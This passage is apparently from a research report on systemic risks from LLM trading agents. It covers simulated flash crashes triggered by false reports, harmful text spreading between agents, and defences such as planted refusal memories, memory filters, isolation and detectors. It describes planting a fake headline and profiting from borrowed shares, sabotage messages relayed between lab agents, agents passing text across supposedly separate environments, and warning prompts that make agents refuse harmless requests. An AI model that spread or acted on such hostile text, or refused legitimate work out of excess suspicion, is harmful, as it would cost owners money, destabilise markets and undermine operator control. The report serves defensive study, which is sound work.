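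Nagaraj and Lee also give a reason why using different models might not be enough. They conjecture that agents defer more under stress. If so, total harm would jump in stressed periods even among agents that share no model, prompt or tool, because every agent would start to defer more at once. No experiment has tested this conjecture.

### When automation causes the selling

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether a market would be safer if its agents ran on different models. The agents manage savings for many clients and hold 5% of a market of 20 large American stocks, whose underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each agent predicts which stocks will do well and adjusts its client's portfolio. An automatic risk rule can then override the result. Half of the agents have a rule that sells when prices become more volatile, and 30% have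 one that halves a client's holdings after they fall 15% from their peak.

The agents' views are highly correlated. Kohli takes the correlation of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, assigns 80.5% of the agents to one provider to match its share of chatbot use, and allows for some differences between clients. The agents' views are then as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise the equivalent number of investors only to 3.5.

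The simulation measures how far the agents' own trades push down the whole market over five days, and takes the smallest drop among the worst 1% of cases. We can call this the market-wide tail loss.

| Change | Market-wide tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| More weight on each client's circumstances | 3% to 6% larger |
| Random noise added to the agents' views | Up to 12% larger |
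| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | 52% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

Varying the agents' views does so little because an agent acting on a view usually moves money from one stock to another. Suppose 1,000 agents all prefer stock A to stock B, and each sells $1,000 of B to buy A. The price of B falls and the price of A rises, but no money leaves the market. If risk rules make the same 1,000 agents each sell $1,000 of stock for cash, $1 million leaves the market at once. Replacing the model behind an agent's views doesn't change when its risk rule makes it sell, because the rule reacts to the same market volatility as the other agents' rules.

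Correlated views damage individual stocks because many agents crowd into or out of the same ones. In the simulation, though, that crowding slightly reduced losses across the market as a whole. An extra sale moved a stock's price less when orders for it were already lopsided, so the automatic selling had a smaller effect. This is why more varied views could make the tail loss a little larger. The reduction mostly disappeared when Kohli made price impact proportional to order size, so it may not exist in real markets.

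A comparison with traditional automated advisers also points to automation as the cause. Kohli gave agents and traditional advisers identical views and risk rules, but the traditional ones reviewed each client only once a month, on different days. The agents, which checked every day and traded immediately, caused 1.5 to 1.9 times the tail loss.

The best remedy depends on the rule. When all agents had the volatility rule, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. All agents see the same rise in volatility, so it helps if their rules react at different levels. For the rule based on losses, slower trading cut the tail loss by 34%, while varied settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times, but each then sells half of their holdings at once.

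The speed of the decline also mattered when Kohli replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. The three remedies together reduced this to 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents made the final low slightly shallower because they had sold early and bought back before the bottom.

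The number of providers did matter in another test. Kohli made one provider's agents falsely pessimistic for five days, as a compromised model might. The market fell 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false pessimism reached every provider's agents, the market fell 1.2% to 1.3%, whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

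This test shows that agents' views can move the whole market if they are about the whole market. In the simulation they usually aren't, because each client has a fixed long-term share of wealth in stocks and the agent mainly chooses among stocks. An agent with its own brokerage account may be free to sell everything. If thousands of such agents concluded on the same morning that all stocks were overpriced, they would cause a market-wide sale even without a risk rule. So the finding that different models don't help applies better to supervised savings accounts than to accounts where the agent decides how much to hold in cash.

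Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, and the simulated agents follow fixed rules instead of running on LLMs. The share of agents with each risk rule is an assumption, since there is almost no data on real agents' trades. No other traders in the simulation anticipate the agents' sales, and such traders could make those sales either less or more harmful. The three remedies together cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, but all 14 kept the same basic design.

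### Requiring different models

A rule requiring firms to use different models would help most if one provider's model failed or an attacker took it over. In Kohli's test, the damage grew with the provider's share, so limiting the largest share would help even if only a few providers remained. Such a rule would also reduce the dependence on a small number of model and cloud companies that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes as a single point of failure.

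The rule would do little against a false report that every model accepts. To guard against one, agents need separate sources of news or a check on the report before they trade. The rule would also do little about risk rules that all trigger sales at the same moment. Brokers could vary the settings of those rules and slow down large sales without changing any model, and in the simulation this had no measurable cost to clients.

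Counting providers would be a poor way to enforce diversity, because models from different companies can share errors. A regulator would have to test the models on the same situations and measure how often they go wrong together. Even that test would miss similarities in how the agents are automated. Across 240 simulated markets with varied designs, the concentration of providers did not help predict market-wide tail losses. An index based on the agents' combined trading, price impact and volatility explained 56% of the differences in those losses.

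Firms also have little reason to diversify on their own. Ross and colleagues point out that each firm gains from using the most capable model, while the harm from similar behaviour falls on everyone. Under their formula, a set of weaker models with an error variance of 0.030, compared with 0.021 for the best ones, but a correlation of only 0.2 would have a floor of 0.2 × 0.030 = 0.006, well below the best models' 0.010. A market with many agents would therefore make smaller errors with the weaker models, but a firm that switched to them would see the variance of its own errors rise by 43%.

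## How a false report or a large sale becomes a crash

A price crashes when sellers offer more shares than buyers will take near the current price. One bad input can cause this if many agents sell because of it, or if a few sell and the falling price makes others sell too. The number of agents needed depends on how they respond to bad news and falling prices, and on how fast buyers step in.

Wang and Saxena measured how three LLMs respond and let simulated agents trade on those responses, as part of FARSIGHT, their framework for assessing trading agents. Their study is the closest test so far of the whole sequence from a false report to a crash, because Kohli's simulated agents followed fixed rules and the market Ross and colleagues built had no attacker planting a headline.

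### How three models respond to bad news

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each test, the model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase or ExxonMobil. It received a snapshot of recent prices and the profit or loss on its position, and had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold. The price change over the previous five minutes took one of nine values, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, and the position was either new or already showing a 3% loss. Half of the snapshots also contained an unsourced report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was investigating the company's accounts. There were 108 snapshots in total (9 price changes × 2 positions × 2 report conditions × 3 companies), and each model answered each snapshot three times.

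When the snapshot contained the report, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. In a smaller follow-up with DeepSeek and Luna, a profit warning or the chief executive's resignation had much the same effect. The results were also much the same when the prompt included analysts' summaries and advice from a risk manager, which suggests that adding such roles to an agent wouldn't protect it.

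The models differed more when there was no report. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. A market full of Luna agents could therefore start a crash after a false report but would not deepen one that began elsewhere, while DeepSeek agents could do both.

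Wang and Saxena also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time in response to a fake press release about the technology company Emulex. In another of the hoaxes, from 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost $136 billion in value. DeepSeek sold in response to this report in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%. Luna almost always held its shares after this report and after a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation.

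Gemini's answers to the AP hoax changed when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, instead of saying "the President," as the test version did. With Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It apparently remembered the event rather than judging whether the claim was plausible. A safety test built on famous hoaxes could therefore make a model look much more careful than it would be with a new hoax.

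### The simulated market

The market has one stock and runs for an hour in one-second steps. The stock's fundamental value stays at $100, so any price below that is too low. Each second, the price moves according to how many more shares traders sell than buy. In a calm market, net sales of 1,000 shares lower the price by 40 cents. This effect can grow fivefold when the price has been volatile over the last minute, because buyers tend to withdraw from volatile markets.

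Value traders push the price back towards the fundamental value of $100. They buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below that value, so at $95 they buy 400 shares per second.

Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds. Wang and Saxena chose this interval because TradingAgents, a popular free design in which several agents debate each trade, needed at least that long to decide. The agents start their cycles at different times. The simulation draws each decision at random, with probabilities taken from the models' real answers in similar conditions.

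The false report about an SEC investigation arrives after ten minutes. It reaches each agent with a probability of 14 in 15, because 14 of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena examined read news. Without agents, the report lowers the price by 0.1%. They ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall to at least 5% below fundamental value as a flash crash.

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the report caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. This rate rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. Rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of DeepSeek's.

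In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the report, until the first orders arrived. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as the value traders bought, too late for the owners whose agents had already sold. In runs like this, agents sold 63% of their shares at least 5% below what they were worth. Somebody who had sold borrowed shares before planting the report could buy them back at the lower price and keep the difference, without taking over any agents.

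### Why the speed of selling matters

The 400 agents own 120,000 shares between them. When they sold in response to the false report, the price fell about 9.6%. In another test, a single seller sold 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes, and the price fell only 2.6%.

Most of the difference comes from the speed of the sales. The large seller sells 120,000 shares over 600 seconds, or 200 per second. Value traders buy 80 shares per second for each dollar the price is below fundamental value. They therefore match the seller when the price is 200 / 80 = $2.50 below that value, and the price settles near $97.50. For a larger sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, or about 733 per second, the same calculation predicts a fall of $9.17. The simulated price fell 9.2%.

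The false report reaches about 373 of the 400 agents, which own 112,000 shares. If they all sell within one 240-second cycle, they sell about 467 shares per second, and the predicted fall is 467 / 80 = $5.83. The actual fall is almost four dollars larger, and this calculation does not explain the difference.

The rest probably comes from sell orders that happen to arrive almost together. Each agent sells its 300 shares in one order, which lowers the price by 60 cents at the highest price impact. Three extra orders in quick succession would lower it by $1.80 before the value traders could bring it back up.

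Bunching would also explain how 200 agents can cause a crash. Their average rate of selling should lower the price by only about $2.90, well short of the $5 drop that counts as a flash crash. In Wang and Saxena's tests, 200 agents never caused a crash when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, or when price impact stayed constant instead of rising with volatility. Neither change prevented a crash with 400 agents, whose average rate of selling is enough by itself to cause one.

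### When agents sell because the price fell

Agents can make a fall in price worse even without a false report. In a market without agents, a sale of 120,000 shares lowered the price by 2.6%. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the same sale led to a flash crash in 94% of runs. The first fall put the agents' positions at a loss, so some of them sold, and their sales deepened the others' losses. Gemini agents bought some of the shares on offer, but 800 of them still turned the sale into a crash in 92% of runs. Luna agents made no difference because they ignored price changes.

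The agents also deepened a crash that had already begun. The sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes was meant to resemble the real crash of May 2010.

| Number of DeepSeek agents | Deepest fall in the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% |
| 200 | 13.8% |
| 400 | 17.3% |
| 800 | 23.7% |

With 400 agents, their owners ended the hour 6.9% worse off than if they had simply held their shares.

Selling can hurt an agent's owner even when the bad news is true. In another test, the stock's value fell by 8%. The agents' sales then pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, depending on the model, and their owners lost 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points more than owners who held on. An agent that judges the news correctly can still sell well below the stock's value if hundreds of others make the same judgment in the same four minutes.

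The figures for price-driven selling depend on only nine answers per model in each market condition. Wang and Saxena repeatedly resampled those answers to see how much this mattered. The 17.3% fall was fairly stable, staying between 15.8% and 18.1% in most samples. But the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%, and for 800 Gemini agents it ranged from 0% to 100%. The number of agents needed to turn the smaller sale into a crash is therefore much less certain than the finding that agents deepen a severe one.

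### What makes a crash more or less likely

Wang and Saxena then changed one feature of the simulation at a time, using DeepSeek's answers unless otherwise stated.

| Change | Runs that crashed after the false report, 200 agents | Same, 400 agents | Deepest fall in the outside crash, without agents and with 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 9.2%, 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 9.2%, 35.9% |
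| Each agent on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2%, 13.3% |
| Twice the buying by value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6%, 8.6% |
| Half the buying by value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.4%, 31.6% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 9.2%, 11.2% |
| Five kinds of investor | 4% | 100% | 9.2%, 14.1% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 9.2%, 12.8% |

Faster decisions made the outside crash far worse, because agents could sell while the price was still falling. For a group of agents that sell into a fall, faster models make trading less safe unless something outside the model limits their trading, as the controls that Wang and Saxena tested did.

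Giving agents different decision cycles helped most against the false report, because it spread the same sales over a longer time. Real agents already run on different schedules, so this version may be more realistic than the main one. The market still crashed in 97% of this version's runs with 600 agents. Owners could also accidentally undo the protection. If thousands of them tell their agents to check the market when it opens each morning, the agents will decide at nearly the same moment.

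Mixing the three models barely reduced the crashes caused by the false report, because all three sell when they read it. Mixing helped more in the outside crash, because a third of the agents behaved like Luna and ignored the falling price. A mixture of models therefore helps when its members respond differently to the particular event.

The five kinds of investor came from a sentence added to the prompt, which described the owner as a long-term saver, a value investor, a cautious retiree, a day trader or a momentum trader, who buys rising stocks and sells falling ones. This description of a trading style can matter more than the choice of model. DeepSeek sold less often after the report because the long-term savers and value investors held their shares. But the momentum traders made Luna more prone to crashes. With identical prompts, 400 Luna agents never turned the smaller sale into a crash,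 while with the five kinds of investor they did so every time.

Crashing a deeper market takes more agents, roughly in proportion to its depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, but to cause a crash, those agents would all have to own the same stock, read the same false report and react as if they all ran the same model.

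### What the simulation leaves out

The settings for price impact and value traders do not come from one real stock's order book. The sale of 120,000 shares is worth about $12 million, and Wang and Saxena compare its effect to that of such a sale in a thinly traded stock. So the threshold of 200 to 300 agents doesn't apply to Microsoft, even though it was one of the stocks in the models' prompts.

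The simulated value traders are also too reliable. They know that the stock is worth exactly $100, and they never run out of money. In a real crash, buyers may wait in case the sellers know something they don't. That would make a real market more fragile than the simulated one.

Other omissions make a crash more likely in the simulation than in a real market. The company can't deny the report, and the agents can't look for a second source because the prompt gives them only one headline and requires them to place an order. A deployed agent with a search tool might find no other report and wait, as Luna did with the AP hoax. Nobody has measured which of these omissions matters more, so the simulation gives a believable mechanism for a crash but not the probability of one in a given market.

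The agents drew their answers from a table of earlier replies, and a live model might have behaved differently as the price collapsed. To test this, Wang and Saxena had Luna make every decision live for ten minutes after the false report. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, the same as with the table.

The simulation has only one stock, so it can't show how a fall spreads through a whole market. Evidence on that has to come from real events.

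### Four real events

Each of these events involved an error or a large sale in a market where others could react, though none involved LLM agents.

| Event | Did others copy the fault? | Did they react to prices? | Did they share a position or a source? | Did they trade against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex hoax, 2000 | News services repeated it | Probably | Yes, the same false report | Yes, as the price recovered |
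| Quantitative funds, 2007 | No | Yes | Yes, similar portfolios | Too little at first |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | No | Yes | Not the main cause | Yes, but this also spread the fall |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | Not enough to cause a wider crash | No | Yes, at Knight's expense |

In August 2000, Mark Jakob emailed a fake press release about the company Emulex to Internet Wire, a distributor of company announcements where he had recently worked. According to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*, the release claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex, that the company's chief executive had resigned and that it was lowering its reported earnings. Several news organisations republished it the next day. In the following 16 minutes, investors traded 2.3 million shares and the price fell by almost $61. CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000) reported that the shares lost more than half their value.

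In a complaint filed six days later, the SEC (2000) put the temporary loss in market value at $2.2 billion. Dividing that by the $61 fall in the share price implies that the company had about 36 million shares, so only about 6% of them changed hands in those 16 minutes. A small minority of holders can therefore sharply lower the value of everyone's shares, because all shares are valued at the price of the latest trades.

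The hoax worked mainly through common exposure, since many investors read the same false report. News services copied the report, which makes this the closest of the four cases to infection. But they believed the claim they passed on, and their readers had no instruction to spread it further. Some investors probably also sold just because the price was collapsing, though we can't tell how many from the number of shares traded. Jakob was sentenced to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

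**The quantitative funds.** In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose stocks by computer suffered some of the worst losses in their history. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bet on some stocks to rise and an equal amount on others to fall, so that a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect on them. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes heavy losses on August 7 and 8, when the overall market hardly moved, and further losses on August 9. Prices largely reversed on August 10, but many funds had already reduced their positions and missed part of the recovery. By then, reported losses for the month ranged from 5% to 30%.

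They argue that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses in the mortgage market. Its sales moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios, which then reduced their own positions and moved prices further. The funds whose portfolios overlapped most had the largest losses.

Borrowed money can make this feedback powerful. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $400 million to buy $500 million of stock. A 2% fall costs it $10 million, leaving it with $490 million of stock and $90 million of its own money. If its lender allows only five dollars of stock for each dollar of the fund's own, it can now hold $450 million and must sell $40 million, four times its loss. Those sales lower the prices of stocks that other funds hold. The agents in FARSIGHT had no loans, so real agents that trade with borrowed money could produce a stronger effect.

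In a later paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2010) simulated the returns of traders who make money by taking the other side of short-term price moves. This strategy was profitable before and after the week of August 6 but lost money during it. They infer that firms which normally trade this way, the real counterparts of FARSIGHT's value traders, withdrew some of their money starting on August 8, just when the sellers needed them.

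The funds' positions are secret, and Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative and based only on indirect evidence. But the timing fits their explanation well. Share prices overall barely fell on two of the days with losses, so a general fall can't explain those losses. The rapid recovery also suggests that forced sales had moved prices away from what the stocks were worth.

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% for the day lost another 5% to 6% within minutes that afternoon, then rebounded almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, from the CFTC, which regulates futures, lists it as the joint findings of CFTC and SEC staff. According to the summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), many of almost 8,000 individual shares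 and funds fell by similar amounts, some by 15% or more.

A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to the findings quoted in Mother Jones' *what caused flash crash* (2010), the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

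That was a mistake, because high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second stretch, these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, almost half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. If their trades with each other raise the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program set to sell 9% of the volume increases its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, although hardly anyone new wants to own the contracts.

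The fall spread to ordinary shares when the futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, and traders bought futures and sold shares to profit from the difference. Their purchases supported the price of the futures, but their sales pushed the price of a fund that tracks the index down by about 3%. Trading against an error in one market can therefore carry it into another, which a simulation with one stock cannot show.

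How much the original sale mattered is still debatable, since 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of that day's trading in the E-Mini. But a share of the whole day's volume is a poor measure of the sale's effect during the few minutes when buyers had become scarce. In FARSIGHT, too, the effect of 120,000 shares depended mostly on how quickly they arrived.

**Knight Capital.** On August 1, 2012, an error at the American trading firm Knight Capital reactivated code that the firm had stopped using years earlier. According to Wang and Saxena, Knight's software sent the market more than 4 million orders over the next 45 minutes, although customers had placed only 212. Knight lost more than $460 million.

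Knight was clearly a faulty agent, and its orders moved some prices. But other firms weren't running the faulty code, so they could buy what Knight was selling too cheaply and sell what it was buying at too high a price. Other traders probably gained most of what Knight lost, and no market-wide crash followed. If a hundred large firms had used the same faulty software that morning, far fewer traders would have been free to take the other side of their trades.

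## Whether an infected agent can be isolated

Knight Capital's error did not spread to other firms because none of them was running Knight's code. An infected agent passes its fault to other agents, so repairing it may come too late for those it has already reached. Isolating an agent means cutting it off from the channels it can use to affect others. Owners can do this in advance, by limiting what their agents may send and store, or after an infection, by finding and disconnecting the affected agents.

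### How many agents need protection

Owners don't have to protect every agent to stop an outbreak. Suppose an infected agent would normally infect R others, and a share v of all agents, chosen at random, can't catch the infection. The infected agent still makes as many contacts, but a share v of them now fail, so it infects R × (1 − v) agents. The outbreak dies out if this is below 1, which requires

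v > 1 − 1/R

In the larger runs of the shared-document experiment, R was between 1.3 and 2.1 early on. Owners would have to protect 23% of agents if R were 1.3 and 52% if it were 2.1. If R were 4.2, the top of the range that Zhang and colleagues projected for OpenClaw agents, owners would have to protect 76%.

These figures assume that the protection always works. If it blocks only a share e of infections, the requirement becomes

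v > (1 − 1/R) / e

The best warning against AgentWorm reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, so e was about 0.43. At an R of 1.3, 54% of agents would need the warning to stop the outbreak from growing. At an R of 2.1, the formula gives 122%, so the outbreak would keep growing even if every agent had the warning.

The figures also assume that agents mix at random, but the real pattern of contacts can help the defender. In the document experiment, the most prolific 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions. Protecting those assistants would have cut an R of 2.1 to about 0.65, while protecting a random 20% would have left it at about 1.7. Owners can't know in advance which assistants will spread the most, and some of those in the top 20% were probably there by chance. But the three largest spreaders were also the most widely read, so owners could start by protecting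 the agents with the most readers.

Partial measures can also add up. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats spread as a product of five factors:

R = λ × τ × d × s × p

Here λ is again the number of contacts per day, and τ is the length of an infection in days. The other three factors split the chance of adoption into the chances that the harmful text arrives (d), that it works on the recipient (s), and that the recipient stores it long term (p). Blocking messages lowers λ, for example, and finding infected agents sooner lowers τ. Halving one factor would reduce an R of 2.1 only to 1.05, but halving two would reduce it to about 0.5. According to the same paper, real networks break the formula's assumptions, partly because agents share servers and login credentials and so don't become infected independently.

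### Protective instructions and planted memories

The easiest protection to add is a few sentences in an agent's standing instructions. The one-paragraph warning in *Mind Viruses* worked well, but a warning may also make an agent suspicious enough to refuse harmless requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects.

The researchers simulated a laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager and an agent that operated a robot. Once work was under way, one agent received a message designed to make the team sabotage the laboratory. The message never went first to the manager or the robot's operator, so the harmful instruction usually had to pass between agents to succeed. The researchers wrote 12 versions of the message and ran each three times for every combination of defence and model, for a total of 36 runs per combination. They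 used five OpenAI models from 2024.

Two of the defences were instructions, one to watch for suspicious messages and the other to watch for them and warn other agents. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, added a false memory to each agent's history. In one, the agent had refused an unrelated harmful request, and in the other it had also warned its colleagues. In a separate test, the researchers interrupted agents with six odd but harmless requests and recorded how often the agents complied.

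| Defence | Runs without sabotage | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be careful | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be careful and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented nearly half of the sabotage that occurred without a defence, but they also made agents refuse many harmless requests. The memory of refusing and warning others prevented more than half of the sabotage and had no measurable effect on cooperation. The difference in sabotage prevented could be due to chance, but the difference in cooperation is far too large for that. Perhaps a concrete example of a harmful request helps an agent tell which requests to refuse, while a general instruction makes it suspicious of anything unusual.

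The loss of cooperation could be dangerous in itself. When instructed to warn others, one version of GPT-4o resisted every attack, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 17%. A trading agent that refuses five out of six odd but harmless requests, such as to stop buying a certain stock until noon, would be hard to control in an emergency.

Some failures also don't show up in the averages. With GPT-4o mini, the memory of simply refusing had no effect, and half of the runs still ended in sabotage. Peigné and colleagues note that they tested only simple attacks, and their cooperation score measures compliance with odd requests, not the quality of the team's work. Planted memories are therefore easy to add and worth trying on current models, but they may not stop an attacker who has tuned a message against them.

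### Checks on what enters memory

An infection usually ends with the session if the agent doesn't save it, so owners can also limit what agents save. The strictest way is to make the files that load at startup read-only. In the chain experiment in *Mind Viruses*, agents that saved the message in their standing instructions infected others about three times as often as agents that saved it elsewhere. If read-only instructions had lowered the first group's infection rate to the second group's, those agents would have infected others about two thirds less often. The real effect might be smaller, because the agents chose where to save the message, and those that saved it elsewhere may have been less convinced by it.

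If an agent's instruction files are read-only, a person has to approve every change to them, so the agent adapts more slowly. Owners might not turn this restriction on, and Zhang and colleagues urge developers to make restrictive settings the default. The restriction also doesn't cover shared documents, where an infection could survive and return later in the document experiment.

A less strict method is to filter what agents store. AgentSafe checks whether a sender has permission to send a message and controls access to memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists it under memory partitioning. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on networks of agents running GPT-4o mini. When the attack came through a malicious tool, AgentSafe reduced the share of agents that misbehaved after three rounds from 68% to 12%. It was less effective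 against poisoned memories (38% to 24%) and barely helped against misleading messages (59% to 56%). When the agents ran a Qwen3 model, slightly more of them misbehaved after a memory attack with AgentSafe in place than without it. A filter may struggle to catch a false statement because it can look just like the ordinary information an agent is supposed to remember.

### Separate groups

Owners can also divide a network so that an infection in one part can't reach the others. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, splitting the network into four parts limited an outbreak to 20% of agents. This works only if the parts really are separate.

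Wu and colleagues, the Tencent team, audited 14 deployments of public tests for AI agents by reading their settings and running five small experiments. Such tests often run many agents side by side, each on its own task and with no intended contact. In one coding test, two environments that looked separate were on the same network, and the researchers passed three newly created pieces of text from one to the other. The transfer failed when they turned off the receiving environment's network access, though it could still run programs locally. In another system, each environment had its own network, and a similar transfer failed. In a third, scoring runs shared a workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's results. Some web-browsing tests reused the same accounts and applications, which could carry text from one run to a later one.

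No AI model took part in the transfers, and the researchers supplied the address to read from, so the audit doesn't show how often agents would find such a path themselves. OpenAI's agents did find such a path in July 2026, in the service that supplied their software packages. A firm that relies on separate groups should test the separation by trying to pass harmless text between them, because a diagram of the network may omit a shared account or spreadsheet.

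Separating agents also prevents them from correcting one another. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six teams, which did tasks such as programming and translation. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents talk in both directions. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent compares answers from several others.

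The comparison included only two teams of each kind, and one linear team and one flat team did only programming, the task that errors harmed most. The results may therefore exaggerate the gap between structures. A hierarchy also depends heavily on its top agent. In the two teams where the researchers compared roles, a fault in the agent that assigned work did more damage than a fault in the agent that carried it out.

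*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) ranks team structures very differently when the faults are in the messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks, while linear and hierarchical teams completed about 3%. The flat teams had a second path that carried the necessary information past the fault. The two studies are consistent if a second source for the same information protects a team, since the hierarchical teams had one in the first study and the flat teams had one in the second.

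However, a second path between agents can also carry an infection. A firm could limit the spread and still give its trading agent several opinions to compare by having three analyst agents report to it separately, without reading one another's work. An infected analyst would then have no direct way to infect the other two, but the trading agent would still be exposed to all three.

### Detection and removal

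Since every preventive measure lets some infections through, owners also need to shorten infections by finding infected agents and cutting them off. If R is 2.1 when an infection lasts ten days, owners have to end the average infection in under about 4.8 days to bring R below 1.

*G-Safeguard* (2025) presents a system that cuts the outgoing links of agents it suspects. The system in *BlindGuard* (2025) cuts links in both directions and learns without examples of known attacks. Zhou and colleagues argue that removing the original attacker isn't enough, since the agents it has infected keep spreading the harm. In their experiment, when defenders dealt only with attackers instead of with both attackers and infected agents, the share of agents that misbehaved was 11% higher with poisoned memories and 30% higher with malicious tools.

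INFA-Guard looks for both attackers and the agents they have infected. It tracks how each agent's messages change from round to round and treats agents near a suspect as more suspicious. It replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker, and uses an LLM to remove harmful content from infected agents' replies. The table gives the share of agents that misbehaved after three rounds, in tests that all used GPT-4o mini. It includes two methods from the study of faulty teams: challenger, in which agents question one another's work, and inspector, in which an extra agent checks and corrects every message.

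| Defence | Misleading messages, general questions | Misleading messages, maths | Malicious tools | Poisoned memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 18% | 68% | 38% |
| Challenger | 46% | 14% | 28% | 28% |
| Inspector | 27% | 12% | 24% | 26% |
| AgentXposed, which expels suspects | 49% | 36% | 50% | 25% |
| G-Safeguard | 32% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| INFA-Guard | 23% | 7% | 2% | 6% |

In the study of faulty teams, the challenger and inspector together restored 96% of the performance that one programming team lost to a faulty agent. They did much less against deliberate attacks, perhaps because an inspector that can spot a programming mistake can still believe a persuasive lie. They were especially weak with the Qwen3 model, where the inspector reduced misbehaviour on general questions only from 79% to 76%.

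INFA-Guard is probably less effective than its own paper reports. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system in *PropGuard*, also using GPT-4o mini. In their version of the malicious-tool attack, INFA-Guard reduced misbehaviour from 48% to 18%, compared with 68% to 2% in the original paper. Both papers also count incorrect answers as misbehaviour, so some of what remains may be ordinary error. INFA-Guard adds only 7% to the text that the models read and 9% to the text they write. But it needs at least one round of messages to identify a threat, and by then a trading agent may have placed its order.

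Cutting off agents also removes their useful work. PropGuard traces harmful content back to its source, corrects it there, and has the affected agents redo their later steps. When Yan and colleagues cut links instead of making these repairs, the share of tasks the network got right fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A trading firm could repair its agents' notes, but it couldn't have an agent redo a trade the exchange had already completed.

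A detector also raises false alarms. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a test of a system that judges messages, using 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. The system caught 84% of attacks and flagged 11.4% of harmless messages when it used one model, compared with 43% and 2.2% when it used another.

These rates would produce mostly false alarms on a busy network, where almost all messages are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks. The first version would catch 84 of them and flag about 11,400 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If the firm isolated an agent after a single alarm, and alarms were independent, an honest agent that sent 20 messages would have a 91% chance of being isolated with the first version and a 36% chance with the second. A firm would therefore need several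 pieces of evidence before isolating an agent, which would give a real infection more time to spread.

Wrongful removals may also explain why expelling suspects with AgentXposed doubled the share of wrong answers in maths, as shown in the table. If the system expelled agents that had the right answer, the attackers would have had less opposition.

### Verified identity

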